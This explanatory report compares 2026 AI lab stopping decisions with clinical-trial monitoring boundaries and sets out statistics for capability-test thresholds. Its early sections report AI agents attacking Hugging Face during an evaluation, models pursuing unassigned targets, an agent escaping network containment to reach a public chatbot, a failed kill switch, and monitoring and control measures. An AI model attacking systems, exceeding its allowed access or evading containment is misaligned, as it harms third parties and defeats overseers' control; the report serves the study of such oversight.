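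OpenAI's case for releasing Astra covered two dangers. The first was misuse by criminals or hostile states. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous use), set stricter limits on accounts it considered risky, and at first restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

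That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, leaving the other safeguards to stop it. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk but sets no maximum for successful jailbreaks, so OpenAI could have released Astra with a score of 85% or withheld it with a score of 97% without contradicting its policy.

The other danger was that Astra would attack something on its own initiative. To test for this, OpenAI used the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation that the agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It placed tempting targets around the assigned task and recorded whether the model went after them instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test is relevant because it recreates the failure that had just happened.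 It is weaker evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, and the July incidents had included several that were new at the time.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within ten days of the announcement. On September 1 it planned to make the model available "soon". On September 11 Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for the newly launched model had led OpenAI to close its $200 subscription to new customers. Siddiqui also reported that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories.

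### September: a second escape

On September 20, an agent working on a search task in training found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot outside OpenAI. The consequences seem to have been minor. But OpenAI had written on August 18 that it designed its new controls so that no single compromised job or service could open a path to the internet. It restarted its largest run relying on those requirements, and 23 days later a single misconfiguration allowed a model to reach the internet.

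OpenAI detected the behavior quickly but could not reliably stop it. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later. OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the job, although under its August procedure staff were expected to pause a job if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

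This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all of its most capable models. Kahn reported that during the pause, OpenAI announced it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. This condition is easier to check than the August one, but OpenAI still wrote it after the escape and decided for itself when it had been met.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, having added blocks at two independent layers of its network. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, lists more flaws found by the company's own red-teaming, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated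 computers meant to isolate a program), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate. By then, OpenAI had moved its frontier training offline. Because red-teaming will nearly always find something, a workable condition for restarting would have to specify which kinds of flaw are serious enough to keep training stopped, rather than require that no further flaws be found.

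During the same pause, OpenAI held back a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on September 28 that the company's researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the released model. The update was more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI clearly had some standard for acceptable behavior and was willing to delay a product the day before its annual developer conference. But outsiders could not tell how far the model fell short, or whether the first Astra had cleared the same bar four weeks earlier.

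### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Also on September 28, with training still paused, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its instructions.

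Requiring a safety case changes what happens when the evidence is poor. Under a capability threshold, training continues unless a test produces a bad result, so a weak test favors continuing. If a developer must first make a convincing safety case, a weak test favors stopping because it leaves the argument incomplete. How much difference this makes depends on who judges the argument and how strict they are. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. It expects to revise the guidelines as it learns more.

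In November, OpenAI set out how it now handles a model from training to release. A model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from one of three stages to the next:

- In research, the model trains and takes tests inside a sealed environment. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring here, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm.
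- In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work.
- In external deployment, customers get access. OpenAI runs further safety evaluations first, has outside organisations test its most capable models, and checks the alerts from internal use for changes in behavior.

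According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage. Reviewing a model before staff use it is better than waiting until release, since the July failures all happened inside the company. Research can also involve much larger operations than any customer would run. OpenAI gave the example of a group of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move.

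OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system connects to every job in which a research model produces output, and cuts off that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from stored permissions that take a moment to expire, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. The cutoff happens on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If the system itself fails, the models stop too.

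Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than two and a half hours, but it covers only the time after somebody decides to stop. In the September incident, a person was looking at the problem after 18 minutes, and much of the delay came after that. OpenAI has automated the decision in one case. If its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, they alert the security team and stop the job.

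That automatic stop has more of the elements of a usable stop criterion than any of OpenAI's capability thresholds. It specifies an observation and an action, and it takes effect without a meeting. It is also much easier to tell whether a model has reached the internet than whether it could attack many hardened systems. But the rule applies only after containment has failed, and it stops one job, not the development of the model. People still have to decide when to stop everything, as OpenAI did on September 20, and what would justify starting again.

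### Anthropic's missing filters and its November crossing

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that filters against misuse, which the company had tied to one of its capability thresholds, had been off for 11 months for a large body of contractor traffic. Anthropic had already decided that its models needed the filters and had built them, so a check that they were running would have helped, but a more precise threshold or a better capability test would not.

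Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about them, which limits the danger. But Anthropic's policy also calls for controls on who may bypass such filters, and an 11-month gap suggests that nobody was regularly comparing the list of exemptions with the actual traffic. The company's formal checks are too infrequent to make up for this, since a gap this long could open and close between two of its roughly yearly outside reviews. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapse, and the requirement to publish risk reports gave it an occasion to do so.

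In November, according to Zinner, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, meeting that threshold triggered security, logging and reporting commitments but did not require a halt. Anthropic could therefore go on training models without breaking any promise, even though the threshold was one of the most consequential in its policy.

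### Which halts followed a written threshold?

| Episode | What set it off | Had OpenAI published a threshold for it? | What stopped | Basis for resuming or releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-task model, July | Failures during staff use | No | Staff access | New evaluations built from the failures |
| Hugging Face, July | Agents attacked another company | No | Research runs with code or internet tools; some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, red-teaming |
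| Astra, August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Yes, in words | Work below the new security standard; release | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| Largest training run, August | Hugging Face and Astra together | In part | The run, until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| Network escape, September | An agent reached a public chatbot | No | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | Gap closed, more red-teaming, two added layers of blocking |
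| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Researchers' concerns about its behavior | No; an internal "bar" | Release | OpenAI published no test score that would clear it |

The written threshold affected what happened to Astra. It gave OpenAI's staff a reason to warn about a preliminary result, and it made the company explain publicly why a Critical model was safe to sell. It is harder to argue that the threshold determined the length of the delay, because OpenAI chose both the safeguards and the evidence that they worked.

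The incidents led to wider halts than the possible discovery of Critical cyber capability, which stopped only part of the work on one model. After the September escape, which involved a few messages to a chatbot, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. An incident leaves less to argue about because the model has just used the ability in question. But somebody may already have been harmed by then, as Hugging Face was in July.

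Anthropic and OpenAI each failed to meet a written commitment. Anthropic's filters did not cover all the traffic they should have, and OpenAI took hours to stop a job that its procedure expected staff to pause much sooner. In November, by contrast, Anthropic reached a threshold and halted nothing, because it had never promised to.

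## How do clinical trials decide when to stop early?

In a large clinical trial, some patients get a new drug, others get a placebo or the usual treatment, and researchers compare how the two groups (arms) fare. Patients join over months or years, so evidence about the drug builds up while people are still taking it. The sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) should stop giving patients the drug if it is killing them, and should give it to the patients on placebo too if it is saving lives, but early results are often wrong.

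Some trials had committees to monitor their data in the early 1960s. In 1967 an outside group advising the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, proposed a formal committee for this purpose in the Greenberg report. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that somebody had to examine the results during the trial to keep patients safe, but the people who designed and ran it might not judge those results objectively. Government agencies used the committees first, and drug companies adopted them more widely from the 1990s.

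The 2006 guidance is still in effect. Its longer replacement, the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026, according to the FDA's website. Both documents are advisory. The FDA requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, though the draft strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness. If a trial is so short that it might finish before a committee could act, the FDA suggests building in pauses for review.

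International standards take the same approach. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, tells sponsors in its statistical guideline E9 to plan interim analyses in advance and describe them in the trial's protocol. Under its current guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), the committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

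### What the charter settles

A data monitoring committee works under a charter, which the sponsor and the members agree on before the first interim analysis and ideally before the first patient enrolls. The charter covers who sits on the committee, how the committee screens them for conflicts of interest, when they meet, which data they see, who else may see the data, and what they can recommend. It also contains the statistical plan for stopping early. The FDA wants the charter in writing for the same reason that researchers preregister their studies, and it may ask to read the charter in advance.

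The best-known template for a data monitoring committee's charter is the one that the DAMOCLES Study Group published in 2005. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 real charters with it. All 13 kept the interim data confidential and made the committee purely advisory. But only three required the sponsor or trial leaders to respond to a recommendation within a set time, and only two specified what would happen if the two sides disagreed. One of those two provided for an outside arbitrator. The other allowed the committee to disband, but prohibited its members from announcing what they had recommended.

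The sample is small and unrepresentative because charters are hard to get. Eckstein and colleagues requested charters from 18 published Covid-19 trials and received four. They found three of the commercial charters in court records. Drug companies thus agree to stopping rules in advance far more often than they make them public.

### One interim analysis, step by step

In a hypothetical trial of a heart drug, 20,000 patients are split equally between two arms. The sponsor plans to continue until 1,000 patients have died and have the committee review the results five times, once after every 200 deaths. The committee might have as few as three members, including doctors who know the disease and a statistician who can analyze a trial in progress.

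The second look begins when the 400th death occurs. A statistician with no other role in the trial combines the medical records with the list of who received which treatment. This person is not the committee's own statistician and doesn't vote. If the trial counted something less clear-cut than deaths, such as heart attacks, another committee would first decide which cases qualified, without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

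The statistician's report has two parts. The open part covers the trial as a whole: how fast patients are joining, how many have dropped out, and whether the hospitals are sending data on time. The closed part compares the two arms. It may label them A and B in case a copy is lost, but the FDA recommends that members also receive the key. They need to know which arm got the drug because they would react differently to extra deaths on the drug than to extra deaths on placebo.

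The meeting is divided in the same way. In the open session, the sponsor and the doctors running the trial can answer questions and report outside news, such as the results of a similar trial. They then leave, and the committee discusses the comparison between arms with only the independent statistician present. Afterwards, it most often tells the sponsor to continue the trial as designed, without revealing which arm is doing better. If the committee recommends a change, it gives its reasons and only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

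The sponsor makes the final decision, much as OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. But a drug company's executives normally see none of the comparative results before the committee recommends a change, so until then they can't lobby for a favorable reading or quietly adjust the trial to suit the results. Not seeing the results also lets the sponsor change its trial in response to a new finding from a rival's trial, without anyone suspecting that it was reacting to its own interim results.

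### Why repeated looks need a correction

At the second look in the invented trial, 177 patients taking the drug have died, compared with 223 on placebo. To judge whether this could be luck, the statistician calculates a number called z. When the arms are the same size and deaths are fairly rare, z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of the total:

z = (223 − 177) / √400 = 46 / 20 = 2.3

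If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either arm, and z will be above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, researchers accept this 5% risk of a false positive, so a trial that ended with a z of 2.3 would count as a success.

But the 5% applies to a single look. With two looks, a useless drug has two chances to seem effective. Each look has a 5% chance of producing a z beyond 1.96, and both do so about 1.7% of the time, so the chance of at least one false positive is 5 + 5 − 1.7, or 8.3%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out these probabilities in 1969. The chance is about 14% for five equally spaced looks and about 19% for ten.

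Five separate trials of a useless drug would have a higher chance of at least one false positive, 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Repeated looks at one trial have a lower chance because each look includes all the earlier deaths, so the results tend to agree. But the chance keeps growing with more looks, and a statistician who never stopped looking would eventually find a "significant" effect for any useless drug.

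### Where to put the boundary

To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, the committee must demand a z above 1.96 at some or all of the looks. The value it demands is the stopping boundary. The three classic designs distribute the strictness differently:

- John Haybittle and Richard Peto proposed a very high bar, usually a z of 3, at every interim look. This uses up so little of the 5% that the final test can stay close to 1.96.
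- Stuart Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, including the last. For five looks it is 2.41.
- Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is extremely high at first and falls as deaths accumulate. At look k of five, it is 2.04 × √(5/k).

The table applies them to the invented trial. The number in brackets is the smallest lead in deaths that would cross the boundary.

| Look | Deaths so far | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
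|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.00 (44) | 2.41 (36) | 4.56 (66) |
| 2 | 400 | 3.00 (60) | 2.41 (50) | 3.23 (66) |
| 3 | 600 | 3.00 (74) | 2.41 (60) | 2.63 (66) |
| 4 | 800 | 3.00 (86) | 2.41 (70) | 2.28 (66) |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.99 (64) | 2.41 (78) | 2.04 (66) |

The last column shows that O'Brien and Fleming's formula requires the same lead, 66 deaths, at every look. A lead of that size is much less likely to arise by chance after 200 deaths than after 1,000, so the z boundary falls as deaths accumulate.

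By a rough calculation, a useless drug has a 4.1% chance of a z beyond 2.04 at the final look. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the remaining 0.9 percentage points of the 5% false-positive rate come from trials that cross the boundary earlier but would have fallen back within it by the end. With Pocock's boundary, the final look accounts for only 1.6 points, and these early crossings account for the other 3.4.

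The z of 2.3 at the second look exceeds 1.96, so investigators using an uncorrected test would stop the trial and declare success. But it falls short of all three boundaries, so the committee recommends continuing. If the drug really works this well, the wait will probably be short, because the same proportional difference after 600 deaths would give a z of about 2.8, enough to cross both the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. If the lead was luck and the remaining 600 deaths split evenly, the lead would still be 46 at the end, but z would fall to 46/√1,000, or about 1.5, and the trial would correctly end without a positive result.

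Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. A final z of 2.2 would count as a failure under Pocock's design and as a success under the other two. To have the same chance of detecting a real effect as a trial with a single final test, a trial with five looks needs a maximum size about 20% larger under Pocock's design and about 3% larger under O'Brien and Fleming's. The smaller increase probably explains why O'Brien and Fleming's design is more popular. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) found 69 trials that had stopped early for benefit under a preplanned rule. Of these, 22 used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, eight used Haybittle and Peto's, and six used Pocock's.

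All these values assume that the looks come at fixed points. In practice, the committee may meet after 500 deaths when the plan said 400, or may need an extra meeting. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with alpha spending ("alpha" being statisticians' name for the false-positive rate). They treated the 5% as a budget, and had the planners decide beforehand how much of it the trial may have spent by any stage. One common choice, which closely resembles O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, allows a total of

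4 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

once a fraction t of the planned deaths has occurred, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. After 400 of the 1,000 deaths, the trial may have spent 0.08 percentage points. After 800 it may have spent 2.4, and at the end the full 5.

If the second look is delayed from 400 deaths to 500, the allowance rises from 0.08 points to 0.3, and the boundary falls from 3.36 to 2.96. The committee can recalculate the boundary without making any new choices. But the method assumes that the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results. A committee that called an extra meeting because z was just short of the boundary would give the drug another chance to cross it, and the true false-positive rate would rise.

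### Why less evidence is enough to stop for harm

If the second look had gone the other way, with 223 deaths among patients taking the drug and 177 on placebo, the evidence would have been just as strong. But few people would have wanted to keep giving patients the drug until deaths on it exceeded deaths on placebo by 66. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

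One reason is that the two findings have different uses. A claim of benefit has to convince regulators and doctors, who may then give the drug to millions of people. To stop for harm, the committee needs only enough evidence that continuing to expose the trial's patients would be wrong, not a precise estimate of how dangerous the unapproved drug is.

The mistakes also differ in their consequences. A committee that looked at the data five times and stopped whenever z reached 1.96 in the harmful direction would stop about 7% of trials of drugs that had no effect, but patients lose little when a sponsor abandons a useless drug. The same rule would stop fewer than one in a thousand trials of a drug that really cut deaths by a fifth.

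If a drug seems to prevent deaths but may also cause strokes, the committee might still let the trial run longer to measure both effects. The FDA warns that repeated checks for harm produce false alarms, just as repeated checks for benefit do. The risk grows when the committee compares dozens of side effects, since a few will differ between the arms by chance.

Planners can write a specific rule only for harms they expect. A large trial of hormone replacement therapy, for example, had a plan for detecting extra cases of breast cancer. For other harms, the committee relies on comparing the arms of the trial. The FDA gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of a diabetes drug. Diabetics have more heart attacks than other people, so no single case could show that the drug was responsible, but a growing difference in the number of heart attacks between the arms could.

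### The torcetrapib trial

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, a drug that raised HDL, or "good", cholesterol, would prevent heart disease, and tested it in a trial called ILLUMINATE. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that 7,533 patients took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. Pfizer planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

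The torcetrapib trial ended in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. By then 82 patients in the torcetrapib arm had died, compared with 51 in the other arm, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). The monitoring board recommended stopping, and Pfizer gave up developing the drug. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the data before December 2. A month earlier, the board had told the company there was no reason to stop.

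The formula from the invented trial gives a z of 31/√133, or about 2.7. At a single look, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about seven times in a thousand. The result exceeds the z of 2.58 needed to cross a harm boundary at the 1% level, but falls short of O'Brien and Fleming's boundary for benefit. The patients were about a third of the way through their planned follow-up, and if a third of the expected deaths had also occurred, that boundary would have been roughly 3.5. If the same pattern had continued to the planned end, the torcetrapib arm would have had about 60 more excess deaths.

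Death from any cause was also only a secondary measure in this trial. The main measure combined deaths from heart disease with heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for unstable angina, so a board that watched only that measure could have based its decision on the wrong result.

### Stopping for futility

A committee can also recommend stopping a trial for futility, which means the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit, even if the drug is doing no harm. Stopping spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't work and frees money for other research.

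The usual calculation estimates the chance that the trial will succeed if it continues. Suppose that after 600 deaths in the invented trial the arms are level, with 300 deaths each. To succeed under O'Brien and Fleming's design, the drug arm must have 66 fewer deaths than the control arm among the remaining 400. Suppose also that the sponsor designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction in deaths. If the drug is that good, the expected difference is about 44 deaths, and the chance of reaching 66 is roughly 15%, down from over 90% at the outset. If the drug does nothing, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Under a plan with a 20% futility limit, the recommendation would be to stop.

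Stopping a trial for futility cannot produce a false positive, but it can produce a false negative, leading the sponsor to abandon a drug that works. It also distorts the estimate of the drug's effect, though the overall distortion is usually small because most trials with a futility rule never trigger it. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (2020) points out that the trials that do stop can substantially underestimate the effect.

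### Why the committee may depart from the boundary

The FDA calls stopping boundaries useful guidelines. A committee will usually recommend stopping when the results cross one, but it is not required to. A boundary covers one outcome, and the committee has to consider the others. For example, a drug may cross the boundary for preventing heart attacks just as signs of liver damage appear. The committee might then reasonably want more data before anyone declares the drug a success.

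If the committee continues after the results have crossed a boundary for benefit, the risk of a false positive does not rise, because the drug must also pass a later test. If it stops for benefit before the results reach the boundary, the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5%, and the trial becomes hard to interpret. Committees therefore have much more freedom to wait than to declare success early. They have more freedom to stop early for harm than for benefit, because the worst statistical consequence is a false alarm.

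A committee that departs from a boundary has to explain why. The FDA recommends that it keep minutes and give the sponsor its reasons in writing, and the agency may request the records after the trial ends. Committee charters tend to offer little guidance on the decision. Of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues read, ten gave numerical boundaries but no principles for applying them.

OpenAI also treats its numerical cutoffs as a prompt for further judgment, so both systems are flexible. But in a drug trial, the regulator can read the stopping boundary before there are any results and the committee's minutes afterwards, so it can tell whether the committee departed from the plan and whether its reasons were good.

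### How early stopping exaggerates benefits

A boundary controls how often useless drugs seem to work, but it doesn't make the measured size of the benefit accurate. Under O'Brien and Fleming's design, the invented trial can stop at the second look only if the drug group has at least 66 fewer deaths than the control group, for example 167 versus 233, a reduction of 28%. If the true reduction is 20%, the trial will stop at that point only when luck has made the drug look better than it is. To stop at the first look, the measured reduction would have to be about half.

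Bassler and colleagues measured this effect by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare. The team compared relative risks, meaning the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If a treatment reduced the risk by 20% in the trials that did not stop early, the trials that did would typically show a reduction of 43%.

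The exaggeration was worst in trials with few events, meaning deaths or whatever other outcome the researchers were counting:

| Events when the trial stopped | Ratio of relative risks (1 = no exaggeration) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 |

After the team accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005), an earlier review of 143 such trials, found that half had stopped after 66 events or fewer.

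Several statisticians objected to the comparison in letters to *JAMA*, which had published it. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor (2010) argued that Bassler and colleagues had sorted trials by their results, so the two groups were bound to differ. The trials that stopped early did so because their results were good, so the remaining trials would look worse even if nobody had done anything wrong. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that combining all the trials on a question largely removes the problem, and that leaving out the ones that stopped early would create a real bias.

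The objection is sound, so 0.71 probably overstates the exaggeration. But Bassler and colleagues had also compared the trials that stopped early with all the trials combined, including those that stopped early, and the ratio was still 0.85. The critics accepted that a single trial that stops early tends to overestimate the benefit. Doctors and patients often have only that one trial to go on, because a striking early success can discourage further trials.

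The two sides disagreed more deeply about what committees should do. Bassler and colleagues wanted rules that require many events before a trial can stop for benefit. In their reply, they called it ethically problematic to stop with fewer than about 500 events when patients need an accurate estimate. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming answered that statisticians can correct the estimate afterwards, and that it would be wrong to keep giving patients an inferior treatment for a deadly disease just to measure the difference more precisely. In the invented trial, a minimum of 500 events would rule out stopping at either of the first two looks, no matter how many patients on placebo were dying.

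Stopping a trial early can also exaggerate its estimate of harm. The torcetrapib arm had about 60% more deaths than the other arm, but the true increase may well have been smaller, because the board stopped the trial when the gap was wide. Pfizer didn't need the exact figure, since any substantial increase in deaths was reason enough to abandon a drug meant to prevent them.

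## Can a capability evaluation support a numerical stopping rule?

The sponsor of a drug trial has to show that the drug works, so a small or badly run trial usually keeps the drug off the market. But if a developer presumes its model harmless, a weak test lets the model pass.

For a dangerous capability, therefore, evaluators have to start from the opposite presumption, that the model has reached the threshold, and see whether the results make this hard to believe. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for example, a template policy for companies behind the leaders, evaluators find tasks that any model with the capability could do, and show that their model fails them even after a serious effort to get it to succeed. If the company can't rule the capability out, it must add the required safeguards or halt development and deployment until it has added them.

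A false alarm, or wrongly concluding that a model has reached a threshold, wastes the developer's time and money. A false clearance may put a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs, and the developer may not find out until someone misuses it. A numerical rule should therefore limit false clearances first.

### A test with 100 tasks

In an invented example, a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can do 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. It tests the model on 100 such tasks, chosen independently. A model whose true success rate is exactly 20% will average 20 successes, but luck will move the score around. The chance of exactly k successes is

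C(100, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 100. Adding up the chances from 0 to 13 gives 4.7%, and including 14 brings the total to 8.0%. If the developer will accept at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that is right at the threshold, a score of 13 or fewer clears the model. By the same method, a model at the threshold scores 28 or more 3.4% of the time and 27 or more 5.6% of the time, so the developer stops at 28. Scores from 14 to 27 decide nothing.

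| True success rate | Chance of clearing (0–13) | Chance of no decision (14–27) | Chance of stopping (28 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| 15% | 35% | 65% | under 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 25% | under 1% | 72% | 28% |
| 30% | under 1% | 30% | 70% |

The test serves its main purpose well, clearing most models that are far below the threshold and almost none that are far above it. It is much less reliable at triggering a stop. A model at 25% is over the limit but triggers a stop less than a third of the time. The developer's response to a middle score therefore matters a great deal and needs its own rule.

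More tasks would narrow the percentage gap between the clearing and stopping scores. With 400 tasks, the developer could clear a model at 66 successes (16.5%) and stop at 94 (23.5%). A stricter limit on false clearance would widen the gap. If the developer accepted only a 1% chance of false clearance on the original test, the clearing score would fall from 13 to 10, and a model with a true success rate of 10% would clear 58% of the time instead of 88%. The 5% limit in the example is a convention borrowed from drug trials, and a developer worried about mass casualties might well want 1%.

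### Running the test again

If a model at the threshold fails to clear, somebody on the team will probably find a reason to run the test again. If the team draws fresh tasks each time and keeps the most reassuring of five runs, the chance of a false clearance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵ = 21%

After 15 runs, the chance of at least one false clearance exceeds 50%. Fixing the number of runs in advance and combining their results prevents this. Five runs combined form a single 500-task test, which keeps the chance of false clearance at 5% if it clears only models that score about 17% or lower. If the runs reused the same 100 tasks, their results would tend to agree, as repeated looks at one trial do, so the chance of a false clearance would grow more slowly with each run.

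Keeping the highest score is more defensible than keeping the lowest, because an attacker would use the setup that worked best. But it produces more false alarms, and so does testing more often or for more dangers. A developer that tests five checkpoints in four risk areas runs 20 tests. If the model is just below the threshold every time and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one score reaches 28 is about 50%. For a model at 15% in every test, it is only about 1%. So most of the extra false alarms involve models close to the threshold.

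With 20 tests, a trial statistician would raise the stopping score, just as drug trials use stricter stopping boundaries when they analyze data repeatedly. A stopping score of 33 would bring the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would then trigger a stop in a given test only 29% of the time, down from 70%. That loss of sensitivity is not worth it if an alarm first leads to closer inspection.

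Adding risk areas does not raise the maximum chance of a false clearance, provided the model must clear all of them, because a model that is dangerous in one area still has at most a 5% chance of passing that area's test. It does make safe models more likely to fail at least one test. A safe model with a true rate of 10% in all four areas would clear all four only 59% of the time.

### Leaving room for growth

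An early-warning threshold has to be low enough to allow for the capabilities a model may gain before the next test. METR's template calls for a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The template also calls for a full evaluation every six months, because people find ways to get more out of a finished model. Before a larger training run, the developer must argue in a safety case that the run won't take the model past a threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards.

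In the 100-task example, assume that earlier models have at most doubled their odds of success from one test to the next. The 20% threshold means odds of 1 to 4, and half of that is 1 to 8, or a success rate of 11%. The developer therefore has to show that the model is below 11% today, which lowers the clearing score from 13 to 5. A model at 10%, which used to clear 88% of the time, now clears only 6% of the time, and a model has to be at about 3% to have a 90% chance of clearing. Testing twice as often would raise the early-warning threshold to 15% and the clearing score to 8, because the model would have less time to improve between tests.

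An early-warning threshold relies on an estimate of how fast an ability will grow, and some abilities jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, gives each problem's difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. The earlier models that AISI tested solved problems that would take the student up to about six minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems. If a dangerous ability grew like this, an early-warning threshold that allowed for a doubling would be far too high.

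Another way to get early warning is to test for the components of a dangerous ability. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, calls these precursory capabilities, meaning skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. He wants standards bodies to draw up a common list of them, so that companies would have penultimate red lines to watch before a model reaches the last one. A component skill is often easier to define and test than "meaningful" help with a weapon. But the list depends on experts knowing which skills are indispensable, and one large experiment has shown that they can be very wrong about this.

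### When the tasks resemble each other

The calculations so far assume that results on different tasks are independent, given the model's overall success rate. Real tests often break this assumption. For example, a set of 100 hacking tasks might consist of 20 groups of five, where the tasks in each group rely on the same kind of software flaw. A model that can exploit that kind of flaw will tend to pass all five.

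If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the 100 tasks give about as much information as 33 independent ones. A model at the threshold would then score 13 or fewer roughly 17% of the time, more than three times as often as the developer intended.

Widening the margin by lowering the clearing score to 8 brings the chance of false clearance back to about 5%. The developer can estimate the correlation from the results of earlier models. But a model at 10% would then clear only about 40% of the time, so the developer would do better to write more varied tasks.

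### When the test brings out too little, or too much

Weak elicitation is harder to fix because it pushes every score down. If evaluators bring out only half of what a determined attacker could, a model with a true rate of 24% will score like a model at 12% and clear about 69% of the time. Adding tasks makes the problem worse, since the test then measures the wrong rate more precisely. On the 400-task test, the same model would clear almost every time.

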